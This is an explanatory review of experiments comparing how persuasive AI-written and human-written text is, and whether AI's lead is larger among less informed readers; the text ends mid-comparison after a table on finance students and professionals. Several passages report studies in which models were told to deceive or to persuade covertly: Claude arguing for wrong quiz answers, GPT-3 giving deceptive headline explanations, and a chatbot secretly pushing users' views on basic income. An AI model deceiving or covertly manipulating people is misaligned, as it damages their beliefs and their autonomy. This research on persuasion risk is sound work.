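In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings, some good and some bad. Half of each kind included a statement about the brain that was irrelevant to the logic. Neuroscience experts, students on a neuroscience course and people with no background in the subject all found the good explanations more satisfying than the bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to the students and the novices, but not to the experts.

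This is unusually direct evidence that a cue can sway less informed readers but not better informed ones. Resisting such a cue may take a lot of knowledge, since it worked on students who were learning neuroscience at the time.

According to *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025), other researchers have since found that technical language makes explanations more satisfying in neuroscience, mathematics and other sciences, and that the extra length doesn't fully account for this. Cruz and Lombrozo then ran nine experiments, with 6,698 people in total, to find out when jargon helps and why.

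In one experiment, people read a circular explanation of why some sweets give off light when crushed, which essentially said that crushing them can produce light. Other versions included jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, either added to the plain text or in place of plain words. Two further experiments did the same with a minimal explanation and with a complete one that described each step from cause to effect. The table shows by how many points jargon raised or lowered the average ratings.

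| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon in place of plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, by 0.68 points, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. It never made an explanation easier to understand and usually made it harder.

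Cruz and Lombrozo think readers can tell that a circular explanation has a gap but assume that the unfamiliar terms fill it. Their evidence is that people said circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" worked too, so readers can't have been learning anything from the words. In one of the experiments with invented terms, 1,012 people read the explanations as social media posts, and jargon still raised satisfaction by about 0.3 points.

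Jargon could also make explanations more satisfying by making the writer seem like an expert. It made the writers of both complete and circular explanations seem more expert, but only the circular explanations became more satisfying, so apparent expertise can't fully account for the effect.

The effect of jargon shrank when people had to think about what they had read. Cruz and Lombrozo asked 512 people to rate circular explanations, explain the same phenomena themselves, and then rate the original explanations again. People rated the versions with jargon about 1.1 points higher the first time and about 0.5 points higher the second. People scrolling through a feed rarely stop to explain things to themselves, so jargon may keep more of its initial effect on them.

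Plain language can also make readers more confident than they should be. In 2017 Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had laypeople read popular science articles and articles meant for experts. The readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of them.

This may apply to different texts than the findings on jargon do, which would explain why the two seem to conflict. A few technical terms could help a post that only asserts that the tap water is safe, because they make it look as though there is a reason. A post that explains how the chemical breaks down would probably do better in plain words. A writer can use either approach to persuade people who know no chemistry, even if the water is unsafe.

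### What follows for AI text

In an experiment where everyone reads the text, both theories give some reason to expect readers who know little to be more susceptible to persuasion in general, because they have fewer objections to hand and may accept more of what they read. This expectation is rough, since it depends on the text and on whether readers trust the cues enough to act on them. Li and colleagues report that participants without professional knowledge relied on the conclusions in the material they read but also tended to stick to their initial opinions.

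Neither theory predicts that AI will persuade better than humans, because neither is about who wrote the text. Even if people who know little about a topic are easier to persuade in general, the gap between AI and human text will depend on knowledge only if the texts differ in some way that matters more to either these readers or knowledgeable ones.

A simple model shows what kind of difference would do this. Suppose that a text's persuasive effect is a weighted average of two parts, the effect its arguments would have on a reader who went only by arguments and the effect its cues would have on a reader who went only by cues. Let $w$ be the weight that a reader gives to arguments. Petty and Cacioppo describe their theory in words, so this is a simplification of it and not their own formula. If $\Delta Q$ is AI's lead over human text in arguments and $\Delta C$ is its lead in cues, then

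$$\text{AI advantage} = w\,\Delta Q + (1 - w)\,\Delta C$$

$$\text{difference by knowledge} = (w_{\text{better}} - w_{\text{less}})(\Delta C - \Delta Q)$$

Better informed readers give more weight to arguments, so the first bracket is positive, and the difference by knowledge is above zero only if AI's lead in cues is larger than its lead in arguments. The table gives arguments a weight of 0.2 for less informed readers and 0.8 for better informed ones. The leads are invented and are in percentage points.

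| AI's lead in arguments | AI's lead in cues | AI advantage, less informed | AI advantage, better informed | Difference by knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.2 | −2.4 |

The common claim about AI text requires something like the first row, where AI posts look more expert than human ones but have only slightly better arguments. If AI's main strength is finding better arguments, as in the last row, its advantage should be largest among readers who can recognize better arguments.

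How many more cues AI text has than human text also depends on the human writer. A toxicologist's post already has the technical terms and authoritative tone that a lay reader might go by, so AI may have little to add. AI text could have many more of these cues than a post by someone who knows no toxicology.

Under the theory of reception and acceptance, AI text might also persuade more because it is easier to understand. Suppose that half of low-knowledge readers understand the toxicologist's post and 70% understand the model's, and that 80% of those who understand either post accept it. The toxicologist's post would then persuade 40% of them and the model's 56%. Readers who know chemistry understand both posts, so the clearer writing makes no difference to them. AI would therefore have a larger advantage among less informed readers, without relying on jargon or false authority.

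## Experiments comparing AI and human persuaders across all readers

Theories of persuasion don't predict whether AI persuades better than people do, so researchers have tested this in experiments. Models from before 2025 were, on average, about as persuasive as people. In text conversations, newer models are clearly more persuasive than people, including champion debaters. Their lead seems much smaller with single texts, which are closer to what people read on social media.

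### Single texts

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared real propaganda with articles by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They ran the experiment in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. They took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia, on subjects such as US drone strikes and medical shortages in Syria. They had GPT-3 write three articles on each subject, giving it a sentence or two with the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style.

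The 8,221 US adults in the experiment each read about two of six subjects and rated their agreement with the main point for each of the six. Their answers on the four subjects they hadn't read about served as the control. Without an article, 24.4% agreed with the main point, compared with 43.5% of people who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda. Agreement was therefore 3.9 percentage points lower with the GPT-3 articles than with the real propaganda.

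Two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't make the intended point. Without those two, agreement was 45.6%, which was no longer significantly below the figure for the real propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues also rewrote the prompts in better English and counted only the most persuasive of the three articles on each subject, which raised agreement to 52.7%. This last figure somewhat overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was, because they picked the best articles using the same answers that they then averaged. An article that did well by luck was therefore more likely to count.

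Only about half of the readers thought the real propaganda was well written, so the human benchmark wasn't very high. The effects were similar across social groups, but Goldstein and colleagues left the role of readers' prior knowledge to future research.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) compared AI messages with messages written by ordinary people. It reports three experiments, run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans, using GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5. Two of the experiments included human messages. On a smoking ban, AI messages raised support by 3.6 points out of 100 and human messages by 3.4. On an assault weapons ban, AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and human messages by 2.4. The AI advantage was 0.3 points on the smoking ban (95% interval −1.6 to 2.1) and −0.5 points on the assault weapons ban (−1.7 to 0.7).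 These intervals rule out a large AI advantage, but the smoking ban interval includes an advantage of one or two points.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* more recently found an AI lead of about that size. In June 2026, AI paragraphs moved its 7,996 readers 1.41 points further than human paragraphs did. The texts came from an earlier stage of the project in 2025, when UK adults wrote at least 100 words on each statement. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from the same person's rating, bullet points or full text. The writers could edit the AI's version and did so 23% of the time.

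AI had no significant lead when readers formed similar impressions of the writer from the AI and human paragraphs. When the impressions were very different, for instance because the AI paragraph sounded much clearer or more confident, AI led by 2.87 points.

AI changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak. It made writers who had seemed unconfident seem about 18 points more confident, but those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3 points. Much of AI's lead may therefore come from comparisons with poor writing. If so, its lead over a toxicologist who writes well would probably be smaller. But the models were asked to express someone's opinion, not to persuade, and a model asked to persuade might do better.

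### The 2025 meta-analysis

The seven studies in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues had 17,422 participants and supplied 12 comparisons. The common scale is called Hedges' $g$:

$$g = J \times \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average with humans}}{\text{standard deviation of individual answers}}$$

$J$ is a correction for small samples that is very close to 1 in studies with hundreds of people. A positive $g$ means AI persuaded better than humans did. The pooled $g$ was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, this is an AI advantage of half a point, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3 points.

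The comparisons disagreed by more than chance would explain. Statisticians describe this with $I^2$, the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies:

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true differences between AI and humans across studies, and $v$ is the variance that chance typically adds to a study's estimate. Hölbling and colleagues found an $I^2$ of 76%. An $I^2$ of 0% would mean that all the studies could be measuring the same AI advantage.

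$I^2$ doesn't measure how large the real differences are, but if the 12 comparisons carried about equal weight, the published interval implies a $\tau$ of roughly 0.1. It then wouldn't be unusual for AI to lead by 0.2 standard deviations in one setting and trail by nearly as much in another, so the average of 0.02 is a poor guide to any particular setting.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the topic area and the choice between a static message and a dialogue could explain the variation between studies. No factor had a significant effect on its own, but the three together accounted for 82% of the variation when included in one analysis. In that analysis, AI did 0.49 standard deviations worse with static messages than in dialogue.

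Hölbling and colleagues warn that this analysis may reflect peculiarities of a few studies, and their list of studies supports this concern. All five comparisons with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used static messages, and all three with Claude used dialogue. Only the four comparisons with GPT-4 included both formats, and in those the dialogues were about politics and the static messages were about health. With so few studies, the effects of format, model and topic are hard to separate. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

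Hölbling and colleagues could not use their meta-analysis to test whether topic knowledge matters. They recorded whether participants came from the general population or were "educated", but not what participants knew about the topic, and they took only one overall result from each comparison.

Hölbling and colleagues ended their search on 22 May 2025, so the newest models they covered belong to the Claude 3 series. The seven studies they pooled include Goldstein's and Bai's experiments and the two dialogue experiments by Salvi and Liu described next. These four studies supply six of the 12 comparisons. The other six come from three studies, on political dialogues, health stories and pro-vaccination messages. The pooled average therefore only partly adds to the evidence from the four studies discussed in this section.

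### Early experiments with dialogue

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Each debate lasted ten minutes and covered one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers told participants which side to argue and measured their agreement with the proposition, from 1 to 5, before and after the debate. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

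The results are in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds that people ended up closer to their opponent's side by 21.9% compared with human opponents, but the 95% interval ran from −16.2% to 77.3%. With personal data, the increase was 81.2% (26.0% to 160.7%). If half of the people who debated a human reached a given level of agreement, an 81.2% increase in the odds would mean that about 64% of those who debated GPT-4 did.

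The experiment suggests but doesn't establish that GPT-4 needs personal data to persuade better than people do. The original article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* (2026) that this came from a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

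Two features of the debates make the result harder to apply to ordinary reading. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, so it wrote less than the human opponents, which may have made it less persuasive. Participants also argued for a side themselves, which tended to strengthen their agreement with it. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants on average moved away from their opponent's position, so a "more persuasive" opponent was sometimes just one they moved away from less.

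The human persuaders in these experiments may have had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid theirs for success. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while the others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

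| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude (%) | Followed a human (%) | AI advantage (pp, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer | 67.5 | 59.9 | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |
| The right answer | 88.6 | 85.1 | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| The wrong answer | 45.7 | 35.4 | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers. When people argued for the right answer, 85% of quiz takers already followed them, so Claude had little room to do better. The larger lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is especially good at deception. Still, Claude's deception lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points compared with people who took the quiz alone, while human deception lowered it by 7.8 points.

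The human persuaders had a reason to try hard, but they weren't experts. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, so a persuader defending an answer to an obscure trivia question might have known nothing about the topic. Claude's lead could come partly from having more information.

The lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each further question, mainly because people followed Claude less when it argued for wrong answers. They seem to have learned to distrust it, which they couldn't have done after reading only one text. In a follow-up experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment, but it did lead when arguing for wrong answers.

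Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found that AI was no more persuasive than humans. They asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions in Hebrew about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Participants then either read paragraphs by GPT-4 or a person, or discussed the questions with one of them on the messaging app Telegram. They changed 19.2% of their answers after a discussion with GPT-4 and 23.6% after one with a person. After reading, they changed 18.4% of their answers if the paragraphs were by GPT-4 and 21.2% if they were by a person.

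With only 50 people in each group, the margin of error on these comparisons is at least 7 percentage points either way. The results are evidence against a large AI advantage but don't rule out a small one. Havin and Kleinman also told participants in advance whether their partner was a bot, which most other experiments don't do.

### Newer models against trained persuaders

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared newer AI models with political advertising. In August 2025, they had Americans either watch a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges, or discuss the issue with one of four AI models. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations raised it by 20.3. The team's earlier study, in a similar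 setting but with an older model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. This suggests that newer models are more persuasive, but their lead over the video may be due as much to the format as to the use of AI, because the AI typically wrote 614 words in a conversation, while the video was short.

The most thorough comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three of its four experiments measured attitudes towards ten UK policies. Participants rated their agreement before and after a text conversation with an AI or human persuader. Software assigned partners at random as people arrived, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with AI about something non-political. A typical conversation lasted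 14 minutes, with six messages from each side.

The researchers told the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to persuade by providing information, and gave the human persuaders far more help than earlier studies had.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
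| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | A four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, the same prizes | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, the same prizes | About 8 more hours, with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
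| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, the same prizes | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 people who entered the tournament. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

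During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed people's views, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

Even the most persuasive individuals don't seem to match AI. The best human persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. These estimates are adjusted towards the average of each person's group, which makes outliers less likely. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if people and AI were equally persuasive.

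AI was also more persuasive on each of the ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its advantage varied somewhat with how much people knew about the issue. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the same firm separately tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). This makes it less likely that AI's lead in the other experiments came only from how people fill in questionnaires. But the canvassers had to type, and might have done better in person.

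AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months. Among the same 2,782 people, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead shrank to 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4), about a quarter of its original size. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

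The AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' effect, though the human effect that remained was too small for a precise comparison. Petty and Cacioppo's theory would predict faster fading if the AI had persuaded people mainly with superficial cues.

### From conversations to single texts

AI's clear lead in these conversations is compatible with the meta-analysis's average of almost zero. The meta-analysis covers older models and mostly static messages, while the recent experiments used newer models in long conversations. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a lead of 4.6 to 8.2 points would be about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Results in the meta-analysis varied so much between studies that a lead of this size in a new setting isn't very surprising. Some of the older dialogue experiments had already found AI ahead, which isn't visible in the average.

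AI's lead in conversations is not a good estimate of its lead in a single post. AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points in conversation, but its paragraphs led those by UK adults by only 1.4 points. The two experiments differed in other ways too, including the models and their instructions, so the gap isn't purely an effect of format. But AI has less room to make its case in a static text. At nearly 300 words per reply, it wrote around 1,800 words in a typical conversation, while most of the static texts in these experiments had between 100 and 300. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raises the possibility that larger models have persuasive abilities that don't show in a 200-word text.

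It is less clear that the back-and-forth itself makes AI more persuasive, even though it lets AI answer people's particular doubts. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive or tailored AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Havin and Kleinman likewise found that GPT-4 changed about as many answers with paragraphs as with discussions. If the amount of information matters most, a long AI-written article might keep some of AI's advantage in conversation, provided that people read it to the end.

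Experiments also ensure that people engage with the persuader, which they may not do in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that group's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

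The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether AI would keep its lead over people in everyday use. It does show how much a chatbot's influence depends on whether a persuasive conversation happens. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, basic income never came up for 40% of the people whose chatbot was trying to persuade them. People can see a post in a feed without the subject coming up first, but they can also scroll past it.

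## Experiments that separate readers by knowledge

Many experiments that compare AI with human persuaders don't separate people by what they know about the topic, so they can't show whether AI's lead is larger among the less informed. One very large set of experiments did separate them, and AI's lead was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 percentage points) than among people who knew more (5.4 points).

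### AI's lead among people who know less

These figures come from the first two experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which people discussed UK policies by text with an AI or a human persuader. The researchers chose 14 characteristics in advance, including knowledge of the issue, and tested whether AI's lead varied with each.

With so many tests, some results could look significant by chance, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sets a stricter threshold for significance so that, on average, at most 5% of the results that pass are false alarms. The only characteristics that passed were people's knowledge of the issue and their attitude before the conversation.

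The estimated lead is 7.0 points for someone at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points for someone at the 75th, a difference of 1.6 points. The P value for this difference is below 0.001, which implies a 95% interval no wider than about 0.6 to 2.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This is direct evidence that AI's lead is larger among less informed people. But at the 75th percentile of knowledge, AI kept more than three quarters of the lead it had at the 25th, which is evidence against the stronger claim that AI beats human persuaders only when people know too little to judge what they read. The 14 characteristics divided participants into 49 groups, and AI had a significant lead in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

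Finding this difference took more than 10,000 conversations with AI and human persuaders. An experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly have missed it, so a small study that finds no difference by knowledge doesn't contradict this result.

Someone at the 75th percentile of an online sample is not an expert, since a quarter of the participants knew at least as much. In the leaking tank example, this is more like comparing the woman who has never studied chemistry with a neighbour who reads the science pages than with a toxicologist. If AI's lead kept shrinking at the same rate as knowledge increased, it would disappear only at a level above the 75th percentile by more than three times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. But there is no strong reason to expect the lead to shrink at a constant rate all the way up to specialists.

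The 1.6 points may also not carry over to social media posts, because a post doesn't give readers the same chance to ask questions. That chance could increase AI's lead among less informed people, but it could also reduce the difference if better informed people ask harder questions and the AI answers them better than human persuaders do.

### Knowledge or prior attitude

Prior attitude was the other characteristic that mattered, and it mattered more. AI-written text led by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement with the policy and by 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The researchers suggest that the difference between the two groups arises partly because people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale.

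This could also explain the result for knowledge. If people who knew more about a policy were also more likely to agree with it beforehand, AI's lead over human persuaders would look smaller among them even if knowledge made no difference.

A rough calculation shows how strong that link would have to be. Suppose that only prior attitude matters and that AI's lead falls steadily as prior agreement rises. If $r$ is the correlation between knowledge and prior agreement, then

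$$\text{apparent difference by knowledge} = r \times (8.7 - 3.7) = 5.0\,r$$

$r$ would have to be about 0.32 to produce the whole 1.6 points. That seems fairly high for ten different policies, since knowing more about an issue probably leads some people to support a policy and others to oppose it. But it is possible, because the elite debaters tried to choose the sides with the best case, and informed people may already have known the arguments for those sides and agreed with them.

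A weaker correlation would explain part of the difference. At 0.1, for example, attitude would account for 0.5 of the 1.6 points. In the main article, the researchers report separate results for knowledge and attitude rather than one analysis that includes both, so knowledge's share of the difference is uncertain. They also don't describe there how they measured knowledge, and random errors in that measure would hide part of the true difference.

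### A special power or a larger effect on everyone

Even if knowledge is the cause, less informed people may be easier for anyone to persuade, rather than especially susceptible to AI. If AI is, say, 1.8 times as persuasive as humans with every audience, its lead in percentage points will still be largest among the audiences that are easiest to persuade.

The table gives two invented sets of effects, in percentage points. Both produce the published leads and are similar in size to the effects the researchers measured.

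| | Human effect | AI effect | AI's lead | AI effect as a multiple of human effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Less informed people are easier for anyone to persuade** | | | | |
| Less informed | 8.8 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Better informed | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| **Only AI gains from people's lack of knowledge** | | | | |
| Less informed | 7.7 | 14.7 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Better informed | 7.7 | 13.1 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

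The difference by knowledge is 1.6 points in both cases, but the practical lessons differ. In the first case, teaching people about an issue would reduce the influence of AI and human persuaders by about the same proportion. In the second, it would reduce only AI's influence.

To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to look at the separate effects of AI and human persuaders at each level of knowledge, not just the gap between them. Experiments without human persuaders can help a little by showing whether AI persuades less informed people more than it persuades better informed people. If it doesn't, the first case becomes less likely.

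### Whether AI moves less informed people further

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with indirect measures of how informed people are. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported four policy proposals, one each on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants answered each question either immediately or after chatting with a language model for three minutes. The researchers secretly told some models to argue for the conservative or liberal side, others only to stay on topic, and the rest to present both sides.

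Models instructed to argue a side shifted people's answers by 10.6 percentage points more than models that discussed the topic naturally, which had no detectable effect. Aldahoul and colleagues had planned in advance to test whether persuasion varied with the breadth of people's news use, their interest in politics and their familiarity with language models. None of these made a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers conclude that the models' influence isn't limited to the least informed.

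The experiment supports that conclusion but does not rule out a moderate difference. When models argued a side, the odds that someone would choose the conservative answer were about 3.3 times as high after a conservative model as after a liberal one. The estimates imply a ratio of about 4.4 for people one standard deviation below average in political interest and about 2.5 for people one standard deviation above it, as would be expected if less engaged people were easier to persuade.

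But this result only just reached significance before the correction (P = 0.049). The estimate went in the opposite direction among people who talked to models that hadn't been told to argue a side. Aldahoul and colleagues treat both results as noise, which seems reasonable, but an experiment this noisy can't rule out that political interest matters.

News use is also a poor measure of topic knowledge, because a retired police officer who never reads the news may know a lot about policing.

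In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants were told only that a headline was true or false. Others also read an explanation by GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because...". Some of the feedback was honest and some was deceptive. Participants also rated their own knowledge of each headline's topic.

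Deceptive labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. People who considered themselves knowledgeable weren't better protected. With deceptive explanations, people whose self-rated knowledge was one standard deviation above average believed the false headlines 0.18 points more (P = 0.02). Self-rated knowledge made no significant difference to the effect of deceptive labels alone or to how far deceptive explanations lowered belief in true headlines.

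Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the reason. People who think they know a topic may trust themselves to spot a bad explanation and so examine it less carefully. But participants seem to have rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so being persuaded may instead have raised their self-rated knowledge. A convincing explanation of how a vaccine affects the climate, for example, might make people feel that they understand the subject.

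The result could also be a fluke, because the experiment tested many personal characteristics. It suggests that confidence in one's own knowledge is unreliable protection against deception, but it isn't good evidence that real experts are easier to deceive. When the AI labeled headlines honestly without explanations, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable ended up with more accurate beliefs about both true and false headlines, so the ratings probably reflected some real knowledge.

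Neither experiment gives much support to the idea that AI persuades less informed people much more than others. But neither tested what people actually knew, and neither shows how well a human would have persuaded them. Danry and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether deceptive explanations by humans would have worked the same way.

### Familiarity and training

Feeling familiar with a topic may affect persuasion differently from having the training to understand it. The experiment by Li and colleagues, whose paper contains the common claim about AI text, includes both factors.

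Half of the 30 students in one experiment were studying chemical or environmental engineering. All 30 gave their opinions on eight topics from the news. Four topics required some knowledge of chemistry, such as a chemical leak in Ohio and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The other four, including a ban on TikTok and the legalisation of LSD, did not.

For each topic, students read a short description, said which side they were on, and rated how familiar they were with the topic from 1 to 5. They then read five messages, some by AI and some by humans, and reported whether they had changed their minds. Finally, the researchers showed them who had supposedly written each message and asked again.

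Students changed their minds less often on topics they knew better. In the statistical model, the coefficient for familiarity was −0.489, which means that each extra point of familiarity multiplied the odds of a change by

$$e^{-0.489} \approx 0.61$$

If 30% of students with a familiarity of 2 changed their minds, for example, about 21% of those with a familiarity of 3 would. The published P value implies a 95% interval for the multiplier of about 0.42 to 0.90, so the relationship could be anything from strong to weak.

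This suggests that less informed people are easier to persuade, but Li and colleagues also report a result that suggests the opposite. They found that students without chemistry training tended to stick to their first opinion on topics that required it, because they had trouble reasoning about the evidence.

This is partly because the two results rest on different evidence. The first comes from the statistical model of 240 opinions, one for each student and topic. The second relies largely on interviews after the experiment, in which students described how they made their decisions. Chemistry training isn't among the significant predictors of opinion change in the model.

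Knowing a lot about a topic and knowing little about it could each keep a reader from changing her mind. Someone who has followed the news about PFAS for years may understand every message and reject it because she has already made up her mind. In the interviews, 86% of students said they were less likely to change their opinion on an issue if they had heard of it before and had a view on it. Someone who knows no chemistry may keep her opinion because she reads two technical messages that argue for opposite conclusions and can't tell which is right.

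This fits the theory that people have to take in a message before they can accept or reject it. People familiar with the issue would be less likely to accept the message, while people without training would find it harder to take in. The easiest person to persuade might then be a chemistry student who has never heard of the Ohio leak, because she can follow the arguments and has no opinion to defend.

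The result for familiarity is also less solid than its P value suggests. Li and colleagues started with a larger set of predictors and kept those that gave the best model, which tends to exaggerate the importance of the predictors kept. The model also includes students' confidence after reading the messages, which may depend on whether they had just changed their minds. This makes it hard to isolate the role of familiarity.

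The experiment can't show whether AI had an advantage over human writers, let alone whether that advantage varied with readers' knowledge. Students read both AI and human messages on a topic before reporting whether they had changed their minds. If a student who hadn't studied chemistry changed her mind about PFAS after reading three human messages and two AI messages, we can't tell which messages persuaded her. The messages also argued for different sides, so a change of mind doesn't show whether the AI or human messages were more persuasive.

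The labels don't solve this problem. For half of the topics, the researchers swapped the labels, presenting AI messages as human and human messages as AI. Students changed their minds less often on those topics. But the same four topics had swapped labels for everyone, so the difference may come from the topics themselves.

A modified version of the experiment could test the common claim fairly directly. For each student and topic, the researchers would randomly assign either five AI messages or five human messages, all arguing against the student's first opinion. They could then compare the persuasive advantage of the AI messages among students with and without chemistry training. With 30 students, though, they could detect only a very large difference.

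### Finance students and professionals

If AI is more persuasive than humans by the same proportion with every audience, it should never be more persuasive with one group and less persuasive with another. Such a reversal would therefore be evidence that the groups differ in more than their general susceptibility to persuasion. Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2025) found one in *Can GPT-4 Sway Experts’ Investment Decisions?*, although their experiment had only 13 participants.

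Eight participants were finance students with no work experience, and five had worked in finance for more than five years. Participants read a neutral summary of a call in which a company's managers discussed its latest results with analysts, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next three trading days. They then read a report that argued for a rise or a fall, written by either GPT-4 or a professional analyst, and made the prediction again. The researchers removed company names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew, and paid more to those who got most predictions right.

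The table shows how often people changed their prediction after reading the report.

| | After GPT-4's report (%) | After an analyst's report (%) | GPT-4's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 31.3 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Professionals | 24.7 | 28.3 | −3.6 |

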